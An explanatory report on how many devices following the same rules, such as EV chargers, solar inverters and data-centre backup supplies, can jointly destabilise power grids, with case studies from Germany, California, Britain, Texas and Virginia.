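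If the cars all start charging within a minute, demand jumps by 3,500 MW, which exceeds the 3,000 MW reference incident for continental Europe. The fastest reserves would have to cover nearly all of it. This alone should not cause a blackout. ENTSO-E's *Report on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2019) puts the grid's response at about 27,000 MW per Hz in standard conditions, so the jump would lower the frequency by about 0.13 Hz, within the 0.2 Hz that the containment reserve covers.

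A random delay of up to ten minutes makes the jump much easier to handle. About 50,000 cars then start charging each minute, give or take a few hundred, and demand rises by 350 MW a minute. The slower reserves can take over part of the increase before it ends.

The delay barely reduces the peak load on the local transformer. Twenty cars on one street that each charge for two hours still overlap for most of that time and together draw 140 kW. If they charged in four groups of five, one group after another over an eight-hour night, they would draw only 35 kW at a time.

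### Frequency deviations on the hour

The European grid already has a problem on the hour, mostly because power stations change their output then. Companies trade electricity in blocks of fixed length, while demand changes smoothly. If demand rises by 8,000 MW over each hour and every hourly block matches the average demand for its hour, scheduled generation is 4,000 MW too low just before the hour and 4,000 MW too high just after it. The actual change is more gradual because power stations need time to adjust their output. The pattern reverses in the evening, when generation drops on the hour while demand is still declining slowly, so the frequency dips.

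ENTSO-E calls these events deterministic frequency deviations because they follow the clock. In the two years before its 2019 study, they made up about 85% of all deviations larger than 0.075 Hz and more than 90% of those above 0.1 Hz. They had also become faster. The frequency regularly changed by 0.003 Hz per second, as fast as it does after the sudden loss of a 600–800 MW generating unit. Ten years earlier, it had always changed at less than half that speed.

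Of the 20 fastest frequency changes in January 2019, 14 came at 22:00. The largest was a drop of 0.098 Hz in 30 seconds. ENTSO-E recommended investigating why that hour stood out. It lists night-tariff changes among the local rules that can cause rapid changes in load, and devices that switch on at 22:00 would deepen a dip that the block schedules had already started. The study is good evidence that changes scheduled for the same time can shift grid frequency across a continent. Its evidence about household software is weak, because it attributes most of the deviations to the block schedules and did not measure how much came from homes.

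Every controller involved in the worst dip of that month followed a fixed rule. The dip had two unrelated causes. A frozen measurement on four lines between Germany and Austria had been giving the German reserve controller wrong information, which held the frequency about 0.03 Hz too low on average. On 10 January, a large evening schedule change lowered it further, to 49.808 Hz at 21:02. An automatic scheme in France then cut supply to industrial customers who had agreed to interruptions, by 1,250 MW within five seconds and up to 1,700 MW within 30, and the frequency quickly recovered.

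ENTSO-E afterwards proposed limiting the hourly deviations to 0.075 Hz, so that the grid could lose 3,000 MW at the worst moment and still stay above 49.8 Hz. If the half-million cars started charging during a dip of that size, they would lower the frequency by another 0.13 Hz, to just below 49.8 Hz, the point at which the containment reserve is fully used. They would probably do no harm if they started at 22:25, away from the hourly dip.

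### What quarter-hour prices change

ENTSO-E's preferred remedy was to trade and settle electricity in 15-minute periods. In the example above, this cuts the error at each boundary from 4,000 MW to 1,000 MW, though there are four times as many boundaries. The European day-ahead market has since made the change. Customers on spot contracts in Finland got quarter-hour prices in October 2025, according to *Quarter-hour electricity pricing brings new opportunities for those interested in flexibility* (2025), from the Helsinki energy company Helen. Continental Europe met its legal frequency target that year, but the new prices applied only in the last three months, so the annual figure is a poor measure of their effect.

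Shorter pricing periods help with generation because they let the schedule follow demand more closely, but they do not have the same effect on devices that wait for a low price. If 500,000 chargers are waiting for 02:00, dividing the hour into four leaves them all waiting and gives an optimiser three more times in the hour to switch. Helen's *Information on switching to the 15-minute pricing* advises customers to look for longer periods with a low average price and ignore individual quarter-hours. That is sensible for a person deciding when to run a washing machine, but software can easily follow all 96 prices in a day, so shorter periods may shift more of the response from people to automation.

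So far, the measured response of ordinary homes is modest. The trade association Finnish Energy (2024) analysed meter readings and contracts and found that customers on spot prices reacted even to quite small price changes, with a flexibility of about 100 W each. A million such customers would provide 100 MW. Kraftringen's *Hushålls förändrade elanvändningsmönster* (2023), a student thesis about customers of a Swedish energy company, found that homes with hourly prices had moved part of their afternoon peak into the night. The shift was clearer in homes with a car charger. It helped the network by spreading consumption more evenly over the day. Price response creates a new peak only when the demand that moves to other hours exceeds the room below the existing peak in those hours.

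Larger equipment has reached that scale sooner. Finland's system operator, Fingrid (2026), reports that companies in Finland have started operating more than 2,000 MW of electric boilers in five years. It finds that demand is harder to forecast and the grid harder to balance when consumption follows prices, especially when nobody knows how strongly consumption will react to the day-ahead price. For the winter of 2026–27, it planned a pilot in which owners of boilers above 10 MW tell it in advance how much electricity they intend to use. Fingrid does not describe the control software, but a boiler needs only a price threshold to behave this way.

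### When demand moves the price it follows

A spot price set the day before cannot change if too many devices switch on during the night. A real-time price can rise in response, but Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) showed in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* that this creates a feedback loop that can become unstable.

In their model, the operator sets a price for each short interval, often five minutes. It knows what generation costs but not how consumers will react, so it assumes that demand will equal that of the previous interval and charges the cost of the last megawatt-hour needed to supply it. Consumers respond to this price, and their response becomes the next forecast. If S(λ) is the amount producers supply at price λ and D(λ) the amount consumers use, then

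S(λₜ₊₁) = D(λₜ)

Suppose supply grows by 100 MW for every euro on the price and demand falls by 150 MW. If the price starts €10 above the level that balances the two, demand is 1,500 MW below its balanced level. The operator prices the next interval for this low demand, €15 below balance. Demand then rises to 2,250 MW above its balanced level, and the next price is €22.50 above balance. If demand fell by only 50 MW per euro, the price would go from €10 above balance to €5 below and then €2.50 above, with the gap shrinking toward zero.

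The ratio of the two responses, 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, is the market's loop gain. Roozbehani and colleagues express it in terms of price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price. They prove that the market settles from any starting point if consumers' elasticity is smaller than producers' at every price. The market can also be stable when this condition isn't met. In one of their examples the ratio reaches 2 at some prices, and they still prove stability using a more general measure of elasticity. Close to the balancing price, however, a ratio above one always makes small errors grow.

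Supply can become more volatile even while the market is still stable. When demand also varies at random, the model gives an upper limit on the average volatility of supply that is proportional to 1 / (1 − θ), where θ is the highest ratio of consumers' elasticity to producers'. This limit is five times as high at θ = 0.9 as at θ = 0.5, and fifty times as high at θ = 0.99. Batteries and automatic chargers raise θ because they make demand more responsive to price.

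Stability depends heavily on the share of demand that follows the price. Roozbehani and colleagues simulated a day with average demand of about 4 GW and a new price every five minutes. When almost all demand responded, prices were 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing. In a second market, with different cost curves and 70% of the usual fixed demand still in place, demand was 2.3 times as volatile. They conclude that a small group of customers on real-time prices poses no serious threat to stability. A successful trial with a few thousand homes is therefore weak evidence that the grid would stay stable if most homes joined.

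Roozbehani and colleagues tested whether better forecasting would help by replacing the operator's simple forecast with weighted combinations of demand in several past intervals. Once θ was above about 1.05, none of these stabilised the market from every starting point, although some worked for small disturbances up to a θ of about 3. The model leaves out congested lines and limits on how fast equipment can change its output. They point out that limiting how fast consumers respond would make it more stable. The model also leaves out uncertain generation, and a grid with a lot of wind power may need responsive demand enough to accept some extra volatility.

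Homes on day-ahead prices are in a slower version of this loop. Their devices cannot change tonight's price, but retailers use tonight's consumption to decide how much electricity to buy for tomorrow. If many devices run at 02:00 and retailers therefore expect the same tomorrow, tomorrow's price for 02:00 rises and the devices may all choose 03:00 instead. Meanwhile, the difference between forecast and actual demand becomes a system imbalance.

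### Devices that respond to frequency

Decentral Smart Grid Control removes the central price calculation. Each device measures the grid frequency at its own socket and treats a high frequency as a low price and a low frequency as a high price. A freezer or charger then uses more power when the grid has a surplus and less during a shortage. The equipment is cheap, and it sends no messages that could reveal a household's habits. Each device follows a fixed rule and responds in proportion to the frequency deviation.

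Schäfer, Grabow and colleagues (2015), in *Taming Instabilities in Power Grid Networks by Decentralized Control*, examined how stable such a grid would be when devices react late. In their model, the flows between different parts of the grid cancel when one adds up all the machines, which leaves a short equation for the whole:

dω/dt = −α ω(t) − γ ω(t − τ)

Here ω is the deviation from normal frequency, α is the grid's own damping, γ is the strength of the devices' response and τ is their delay. Without a delay, both terms shrink the deviation. With a long enough delay, the devices overcorrect, like the batteries in the loop-gain example. Schäfer and colleagues call this the rebound effect. It begins at a delay of

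τ = arccos(−α/γ) / √(γ² − α²)

For their damping value of 0.1 per second, the formula gives the following limits:

| Strength of response γ, per second | Delay at which the rebound begins |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Never |
| 0.25 | 8.7 seconds |
| 0.5 | 3.6 seconds |
| 1.0 | 1.7 seconds |

γ rises as more devices participate, so a delay that is safe for a small fleet may be too long for a large one.

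Shorter delays can cause a different problem by making the machines on a grid swing harder against each other. In a simulated grid of one producer and three consumers, each swing lasts about two seconds. A response that arrives half a swing late pushes the machines further in the direction they are already moving. Averaging the measured frequency over two seconds prevents this, because the highs and lows cancel over that time and the devices hardly react to the swing.

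Averaging adds to the delay, because a two-second average describes the grid as it was about a second ago. In this example, that lowers the rebound limit from 8.7 seconds to about 8. Longer averages lower it further, so they cannot help a fleet that reacts too slowly. Schäfer and colleagues also gave the small grid 1,000 random disturbances at each setting. With averaging and a delay of about four seconds, the grid recovered from nearly all of them and did better than with no delay. They could not yet explain this result. They used the same delay and averaging time for every device and tested only small networks.

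The thermostat maker Themo already runs a similar but simpler commercial system, which has let Finnish customers join the demand response market since February 2025. Thousands of thermostats switch on or off within seconds when the grid frequency deviates from 50 Hz. An average activation lasts 20 seconds, too short to warm or cool a floor. Five thousand thermostats of 1 kW each would total 5 MW, far too little to destabilise the Nordic grid.

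Like the national imbalance price, however, frequency cannot tell a charger that the transformer at the end of the street is overloaded.

### Remedies when every home anticipates the others

Household software will probably become better at prediction. Several respondents quoted in the Nordic transmission system operators' *Summary of the consultation responses* expected trading robots and artificial intelligence to optimise consumption. Even so, such programs may not be able to predict when many homes will draw power at once and avoid those times.

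When the price is fixed the day before, electric car owners have no financial reason to avoid charging at the same time. Even if a charger can predict that 500,000 others will start at midnight, its owner still pays least by starting then too, because the extra demand does not raise that night's price.

If the price does depend on how many cars charge at once, forecasting it helps only when the charging programs make different choices. Suppose 500,000 cars can charge at 02:00 or 03:00, and the hour with more cars costs more. If every program uses the same forecast that 02:00 will be full, all the cars move to 03:00 and the forecast is wrong. If each program instead picks one of the two hours at random with equal odds, the two groups will almost certainly differ by no more than a few thousand cars, and nobody can expect to gain by switching. Experiments are needed to show whether controllers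 that learn from experience find such a split.

The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require car chargers in Britain to apply a random delay of up to ten minutes whenever charging would start or its rate would change. The delay is meant to keep chargers from switching simultaneously, which could cause serious instability, according to Bird & Bird's *United Kingdom*, a law firm's guide to the rules. Chargers must also be capable of a delay of up to 30 minutes and allow the maximum to be adjusted remotely. With a maximum delay of 30 minutes, the half-million cars would add about 117 MW a minute.

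The same regulations can also lead cars to start charging together, because chargers must by default avoid peak hours, which the UK Government defines as 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm on weekdays. Cars plugged in at 6 pm may therefore all be ready to start at 10 pm, and the random delay staggers them to prevent a sudden jump in demand.

The delay costs the owner very little. It averages five minutes, or about 0.6 kWh of charging at 7 kW. At the prices in the midnight example, that costs 12 cents, and only for a driver who needs every minute of the cheap period. The delay also still works if programs adjust for it. A program could start five minutes early to offset the average delay, but each delay is random, so the starts would remain spread over ten minutes.

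The delay rule has gaps. Owners can cancel the delay each time, and an app that did this for all its users would bring back the jump in demand. Chargers providing a demand response service are exempt because a ten-minute delay would make them useless as a fast reserve, but one company may switch these chargers as a group. The rule covers only private charge points at homes and workplaces, so water heaters and home batteries can still start on the hour.

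Staggered prices can spread demand over a whole night. A retailer could divide the cars into twelve groups and start each group's cheap period five minutes after the last, which would turn the 3,500 MW jump into twelve steps of about 290 MW. Spreading the start times over several hours would also reduce the overlap between groups on the local network. This works however sophisticated the software is, because each household knows its own price and gains nothing by predicting what its neighbours will do. It raises a fairness problem, because neighbours in different groups would pay different prices for the same hour, but rotating the groups would even this out over a month. The retailer would also have to redraw the groups as more people buy electric cars.

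A local price that is the same for the whole street helps less. Energiforsk's *Åtgärder för säkerställa en storskalig elektrifiering av fordonsflottan* (2023), a Swedish study of electric vehicles, recommends network tariffs that reflect actual conditions, so that charging software, which now often follows only the energy price, can take the network into account. Such a tariff gives drivers a reason to avoid hours when the network is busy. But if it makes 02:00 expensive for all twenty cars on a street, their software may move all twenty to 03:00.

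A network company can limit charging power directly, without relying on anyone's prediction. If a transformer has 70 kW to spare, the company can limit each of twenty chargers to 3.5 kW, and the total stays within bounds whatever prices the software follows. Charging then takes four hours instead of two. Energiforsk considers conditional agreements, under which customers accept such limits, very useful, but reports that network companies are unsure when to use them. The company needs measurements from the street, a reliable connection to the chargers and a way to check that they comply. It must also release the limit gradually, because lifting it for everyone at once sends all the chargers a new common signal.

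A limit on total power does not prevent a sudden rise below that limit. Nordic TSOs use ramping restrictions to limit how quickly power may change on direct-current links and at generators, and have revised the method for the quarter-hour market. EU law would also let them impose ramping requirements on electricity consumers, according to their *Explanatory document for ramping restrictions*. Such a requirement would be easier to apply to a 50 MW boiler than to 7,000 car chargers.

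Direct scheduling by an aggregator gives the flattest demand. If every car needs two hours within an eight-hour night, the aggregator can charge 125,000 at a time and hold the total at 875 MW, a quarter of the midnight jump. It can also keep each street within its limits if the network company supplies them. However, owners have to let the aggregator decide when their cars charge, and one faulty instruction can shift the whole fleet's charging. Anticipation isn't a problem within the fleet because a single program decides for every car, but it becomes a problem again when ten aggregators with 50,000 cars each compete for the same cheap hour, since each has a good reason to start first.

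## Solar inverters that disconnect at the same threshold

Solar inverters can switch off together because they are all set to disconnect at the same frequency or voltage. Unlike car chargers that start together because they follow the same price, the inverters need no price, clock or message to follow. When the grid frequency reaches a shared threshold, they all switch off at about the same moment. This correlated response requires no learning or optimisation. The rooftop systems in Germany, the large solar plants in California and the small generators in Britain all followed fixed rules.

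### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

In 2005 and 2006 Germany began to require generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar, to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. Germany then had so little solar power that losing it suddenly would hardly have affected the grid. By mid-2012 it had about 31 GW of solar, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network, according to Michael Döring of Ecofys, a consultancy that studied the problem for grid operators, the solar industry and the government.

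Switching off generators is the right response to a surplus, but the rule would have switched off far too many. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that around 9 GW of solar capacity could have shut down abruptly. Döring gives a worst case of about 14 GW, compared with a reference incident of 3 GW. If a 3 GW surplus pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz and 9 GW of solar power then switched off, the grid would be 6 GW short.

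Grid frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006. Döring expected that a similar disturbance on a sunny day would very probably cause a large-scale failure.

Other generators had a similar problem when frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. The ministry reports that 27 GW of wind, biomass, small hydro and combined heat and power plants would have shut down at that threshold. Losing generators when frequency is already low worsens the power shortage, so the shutdowns could turn a manageable drop in frequency into a collapse.

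Changing the inverters' disconnection settings was slow. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the network technology forum of the German engineering association VDE, counted about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kW that needed a retrofit. It estimated the cost at €65–175 million, or about €200–560 per system. Installers had to visit most sites, because remote maintenance was generally possible only on systems well above 100 kW. They could retrofit 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, so the work would take about three years. Electricity customers paid for it through network charges and the renewable energy levy, and owners who refused to cooperate could lose their subsidised tariff.

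The retrofit replaced the common threshold in two ways. It made some inverters reduce their output steadily as the frequency rises above 50.2 Hz. With the slope that Ecofys later used in its simulations, an inverter cuts its output by 4% at 50.3 Hz and by 20% at 50.7 Hz. A fleet producing 9,000 MW would therefore drop 360 MW at 50.3 Hz, whereas under the old rule it would already have dropped all 9,000 MW. Older models that could not do this got cut-off frequencies different from one another, so that they would not all switch off together. The random delay in British car chargers similarly spreads out their starts.

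Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018) reviewed the results for the ministry in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*. The solar programme had grown to about 500,000 systems and 14.5 GW, and the 50.2 Hz part was complete. Low-voltage generators with critical settings could still feed in between 2.65 and 3.35 GW, close to the 3.16 GW that ENTSO-E had set as Germany's limit. The range is wide because nobody had reliable information on the settings of some units.

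Only Germany and Italy had carried out such retrofits by then. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait until the old inverters wore out, which left Germany exposed to its neighbours' settings on the shared grid. The danger was probably smaller than in the worst-case figures. Döring and colleagues point out that earlier studies combined very low demand with high solar output, although demand is usually lowest at night.

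### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a transmission corridor in southern California and caused fifteen short circuits on its lines. One of these faults, at 11:45, led large solar plants to cut their output by 1,178 MW. Relays correctly isolated the faulty line in about 0.04 seconds, which did not disconnect any of the plants. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's large grids, reported that the plants' inverters stopped because of how they responded to the disturbance (*1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report*, 2017).

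About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that measured a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped within 10 milliseconds. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

An inverter estimates frequency from how quickly the voltage wave advances, and a short circuit can shift that wave suddenly. Suppose the shift sets the wave back by 20 degrees, or one-eighteenth of a cycle. An inverter that measures for one-sixtieth of a second, normally a full cycle, then records only 17/18 of a cycle and calculates a frequency of 60 × 17/18, or about 56.7 Hz. Over five seconds, the same shift would lower the reading by only about 0.01 Hz. To keep these false readings from disconnecting inverters, the manufacturer and the California grid operator agreed that inverters would wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency.

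The 10-millisecond setting came from a misunderstanding of NERC's standard, which listed frequencies of 57 Hz and below under "instantaneous trip". Manufacturers believed that a plant must disconnect in this range, but NERC's investigators treated it as a range in which a plant may disconnect to protect itself.

About 450 MW more was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops feeding in current. Many inverters did this whenever the voltage fell below 90% of normal, and took about two minutes to return to their earlier output. Some grid connection contracts explicitly allowed it. About 100 MW more tripped for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

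Reserves covered the loss, and the frequency recovered within about seven minutes with no customers cut off. But the local utility and the grid operator searched their records and found eleven such events between August 2016 and May 2017. In NERC's simulations, a single fault could push the voltage below the 90% threshold at inverters with a combined capacity of about 7,200 MW. NERC's task force therefore recommended that inverters restore their output within five seconds.

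Both this event and the German problem began with rules for small generators. Many of the large Californian plants used inverters certified to a local-network standard that had long prioritized quick disconnection. The disturbance in California was a sudden shift of the voltage wave, which weakens with distance, while the German problem involved a change in frequency, which reaches the whole grid. The repair also required more than changing settings. One manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep feeding in current at low voltage.

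### The British outage of 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, causing a fault that lasted less than a tenth of a second. Within about a second, the Hornsea offshore wind farm had lost 737 MW of output because its voltage control became unstable, and the steam turbine at the Little Barford power station had shut down because its speed sensors gave conflicting readings, cutting another 244 MW.

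Together these two losses came to 981 MW, just within the 1,000 MW that the grid operator had reserves to cover. Small generators on local networks took the total beyond that. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), from the British energy regulator, makes it possible to separate their losses by cause:

| What set off the disconnection | Small generation lost |
|---|---|
| Sudden shift of the voltage wave after the lightning strike | About 150 MW |
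| Frequency falling faster than 0.125 Hz per second | 350–430 MW |
| Frequency reaching 49 Hz | At least 200 MW |
| Not established; lost as the grid disconnected customers | About 550 MW |

The protection that disconnected the 150 MW and the 350–430 MW is meant to detect when a generator has become isolated with a small piece of the local network, where continuing to run could be dangerous. A rapid change in frequency is a sign of isolation, but it also happens across the whole grid after a large loss of generation. By the swing equation, losing 1,130 MW makes the frequency fall faster than the 0.125 Hz per second setting whenever the rotating machines store less than about 226 gigawatt-seconds. The setting had therefore become more dangerous as inverters displaced heavy machines. The operator already had to allow for this when managing the grid, and that day it had held back a group of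 power stations partly to keep a possible loss too small to trigger the protection.

The frequency stopped falling at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds and began to recover. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down, removing another 210 MW of generation. The frequency fell to 49 Hz, and more small generators tripped. At 48.8 Hz, automatic relays disconnected 1.15 million customers. This removed 892 MW of demand from the local networks, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only about 350 MW because small generation was lost at the same time. That was still enough to stop the fall, and the frequency was back at 50 Hz within five minutes. All customers had power again within 45 minutes.

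Ofgem estimated that small generators lost 1,300–1,500 MW in total, quite possibly more than the large power stations lost. Customers might still have lost power if the small generators had stayed connected, because the later turbine failure would have taken the loss above 1,000 MW anyway, and the fastest reserves delivered 17% less than promised.

Ofgem found that no breach by the grid operator had caused the outage, though it said the operator could have done more to understand small generators. The owners of the wind farm and the power station each agreed to pay £4.5 million. The rules did not require the operator to cover the loss of both plants at once, because planners usually treat such failures as independent. In this case, one lightning strike triggered both failures.

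Ofgem received information that manufacturers had configured some small generators to reduce output when the frequency dropped, and that neither the owners nor the local network companies could see these settings. Ofgem could not check how much such settings contributed because local network companies did not monitor small generators in real time.

Britain was already raising the threshold from 0.125 to 1 Hz per second for most generators, making the trigger eight times less sensitive, through a programme described in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver et al., 2021). The programme's first round approved changes to 4,352 MW of capacity, with about £6 million in payments to owners, according to National Grid ESO's *Window One Report*. After the fifth round, its *Window 5 Report* found that a significant number of sites still had to be dealt with.

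### Has ride-through improved?

Newer standards require inverters to support the grid during a disturbance instead of disconnecting, as older standards required. The graduated response that Germany introduced has been mandatory for new solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped stabilise the grid's frequency, according to Clean Energy Wire.

The United States made ride-through mandatory much later. In July 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the NERC standard PRC-029-1, effective 1 October 2026. It covers large solar, wind and battery plants, but not the data centres that can disconnect in a similar way. According to FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), a plant must stay connected and keep operating within set ranges of voltage and frequency, which restricts momentary cessation.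 It must also withstand up to four voltage disturbances within ten seconds. Existing plants whose hardware cannot comply can get an exemption until they replace it. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) reports that a revised version of the standard narrowly failed an industry vote in mid-2026.

Nearly a decade of warnings and voluntary guidance did not solve the problem. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output by nearly 15 GW in total. About 10 GW of this was lost between 2020 and 2024. The grid had many more inverters by then, so the losses could have grown even if each plant had become more reliable.

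CAISO, NERC and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) describes four events from March to June 2024, with losses of 532 to 1,046 MW. (CAISO is the California grid operator, and WECC oversees reliability in the western grid.) The largest removed less than 8% of the solar and wind power that California was producing, so most plants rode through. But in one event, plants tripped on settings that their owners had already corrected, because a firmware update had restored the old values.

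Recent losses in Texas have been smaller. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) put every ride-through event of 2025 below 500 MW, though faulty frequency measurements were still among the causes nine years after the Blue Cut fire. *Recent Generator Ride-Through Events* (2026), by Moore and Valles of ERCOT, describes a fault on 30 June 2026 that reduced output by 401 MW, with the frequency falling only to 59.975 Hz. Most of the plants stayed connected but either lost part of their output or were slow to restore it. Two of the plants had been involved in earlier events and had not finished their repairs.

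A different problem appeared four days later, when batteries overreacted to swings in frequency. After several faults on a line near Odessa in West Texas, the frequency swung between 59.969 and 60.20 Hz within about 20 seconds. This is Moore and Valles's preliminary account, and it is still unclear how much the batteries added to the swings. A ride-through rule keeps such batteries connected, but to prevent many of them from responding too strongly together, the operator also has to limit their combined loop gain.

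### Settings that a supplier can change remotely

The German retrofit took years because installers had to visit each site. Many inverters now connect to a cloud service through which a manufacturer, installer or aggregator can update or control them remotely. A supplier could correct a bad threshold much faster this way, but it could also introduce one just as quickly.

SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, a risk assessment by the consultancy DNV, found that losing control of 3 GW of capacity could significantly affect the European grid and that more than a dozen manufacturers each control significantly more than that, according to Energy Global's *New report*. Bayern Innovativ's *Lack of safety standards jeopardizes grid stability* reports that a few manufacturers can each reach more than 10 GW.

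Experts cited in DW's *How hackers could take down Europe's power supply* (2025) thought it would take 6 to 10 GW to affect the grid seriously. The higher estimate seems more realistic for a grid in good condition, which should survive the 3 GW reference incident, but a smaller loss could do serious damage when the grid is already under strain. These estimates refer to installed capacity, and solar panels produce nothing at night and rarely reach full output together. Even so, a supplier with 10 GW installed could affect more than 3 GW whenever its inverters ran above 30% of capacity.

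Most of the public debate is about sabotage, especially through Chinese manufacturers, which make many of Europe's inverters. Clean Energy Wire reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has warned of Chinese interference. In *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (2025), a member of the European Parliament asked the European Commission why it treated Huawei as a risky supplier of mobile networks but had taken no action on inverters.

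A mistake could have a similar effect, as the Californian firmware update showed on a small scale. A supplier can reduce the danger by updating a few hundred megawatts at a time and watching for problems, but this only catches faults that appear immediately. A wrong trip threshold might not show up until the next large disturbance, when every batch would already have it. The German inverters ran normally for years with the wrong threshold. A learned policy would be even harder to check, because its settings may not show how it would respond to a rare disturbance.

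CAISO, NERC and WECC recommend that plant owners find out what each update changes and approve it before it is installed. A large solar farm with its own engineers can reasonably do this, but a household with rooftop panels hardly can. Grid operators could instead test each new firmware version against recordings of real disturbances before a supplier installs it widely. In the Blue Cut case, the manufacturer used such recordings to find the fault in its inverters, but only after they had tripped.

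SolarPower Europe, the industry's trade association, proposes mandatory security controls for remotely operated solar equipment. It also wants to restrict remote control of large groups of small systems to places with security equivalent to the EU's. These measures would make it harder for an outsider or a hostile government to misuse remote access, but a trusted European supplier could still send the same faulty setting to several gigawatts of inverters.

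## Virginia data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres can disconnect together much as solar inverters do, but they remove demand from the grid instead of generation. On 22 July 2026, after a short circuit on one transmission line in northern Virginia, data centres moved about 3,800 MW of demand to their own backup power. It was the largest such transfer that PJM, the system operator, had experienced. Protection and backup systems made the switch by following fixed rules. Some of the servers they protected may have been running AI, but no AI agent decided to leave the grid.

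### The transfer of 22 July 2026

Northern Virginia has two dense groups of data centres, one in Loudoun County with a maximum load of about 4,250 MW and one in Prince William County with a maximum of about 2,190 MW. These figures come from Dominion Energy, the local utility, whose preliminary findings accompany Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a PJM presentation.

At 07:56, a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled free from the sleeve that held it. Dominion thinks the sleeve had overheated because of badly tightened bolts. Relays isolated the resulting short circuit within two or three cycles, or at most 0.05 seconds.

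Circuit breakers then reclosed to put the line back into service. They do this automatically after a pause because many short circuits, such as those caused by lightning, disappear once the current stops. This fault was permanent, so each reclosing caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage. Within 24 seconds of the first fault, 2,970 MW of data-centre load had left the grid. Dominion recorded a second loss of 1,099 MW about a minute later.

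Load in Dominion's area fell 22%, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW. Within a minute, PJM as a whole went from a shortage of about 250 MW to a surplus of 3,928 MW, and the frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM's operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. NERC allows 30. Voltage also rose. Some capacitor banks, which raise voltage, disconnected automatically, and operators connected equipment that lowers it. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

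PJM believes the high voltage after the first loss caused the second, which would make the event a small cascade, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. The published timings make this uncertain, though. The last two reclosing attempts came 15 and 10 seconds before Dominion's second loss, so the voltage dips from those attempts could also have caused it. PJM's own readings show nearly the whole drop by 07:56:45, almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second loss. The two losses also add up to more than the total. Both companies called their findings preliminary.

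They agree that the relays worked correctly and that the data centres should have stayed connected. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and disconnected too early.

### Backup supplies that count voltage dips

The best explanation of the mechanism comes from an earlier event in the same area. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, reconstructs what happened, partly from discussions with the data centres' owners.

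Reclosing turned the permanent fault into six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds. Data centres protect their servers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies, which take over instantly. Many of these use batteries, either in units of 2–5 MW or in units of 3–4 kW inside each server rack.

Battery systems normally return the servers to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the load only briefly. Other sites use a flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand.

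Some data centres also count the dips. If three occur within a minute, a typical setting, the controls move the load to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it. Bauer (2025), a NERC engineer, calls this "3 strikes you're out". This makes sense for a single site, because its batteries last only a short time and repeated dips may be the start of a longer outage.

In 2024 the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. If the larger battery units had served all of this load, 250 to 630 of them would have switched at once, without any communication between sites.

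The reclosing sequence in 2026 had almost the same timing:

| Seconds after the first fault | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reclosing attempt | 0.5 | About 1 or less |
| Second attempt, first end of the line | 16 | 16 |
| Second attempt, other end | 21 | 21 |
| Third attempt, first end | 76 | 76 |
| Third attempt, other end | 82 | 81 |
| Largest loss of load | 16 (1,260 MW) | 24 (2,970 MW) |

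The similarity makes dip counting a strong candidate for the cause in 2026 too, but PJM has said only that voltage ride-through is the likely cause. Dominion recorded the first loss of load eight seconds after the third dip and three seconds after the fourth. Some sites may disconnect after four dips rather than three, or the measurements may lag behind the event.

Between these two events, on 17 February 2025, data centres in Dominion's area suddenly took about another 1,500 MW of load off the grid. A voltage dip reaches all the sites in an area at once, and those with similar settings respond in the same way.

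NERC recommends that utilities consider voltage-sensitive loads when they configure automatic reclosing. If data centres disconnect after three voltage dips in a minute, a utility could wait more than a minute after the first reclosing attempt before trying again, but the line would then stay out of service longer when the fault was only temporary. Data centres could also be set to disconnect after different numbers of dips, which would split one large loss into several smaller ones, much as Germany's retrofit did by varying the cut-off frequencies of older inverters.

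### Why losing demand is dangerous

A sudden loss of demand raises the frequency, but on 22 July this was the smaller problem. The eastern North American grid is very large, so the frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz, 0.15% above normal. A smaller grid would have less inertia and fewer generators to reduce their output, so the same loss would push its frequency much higher.

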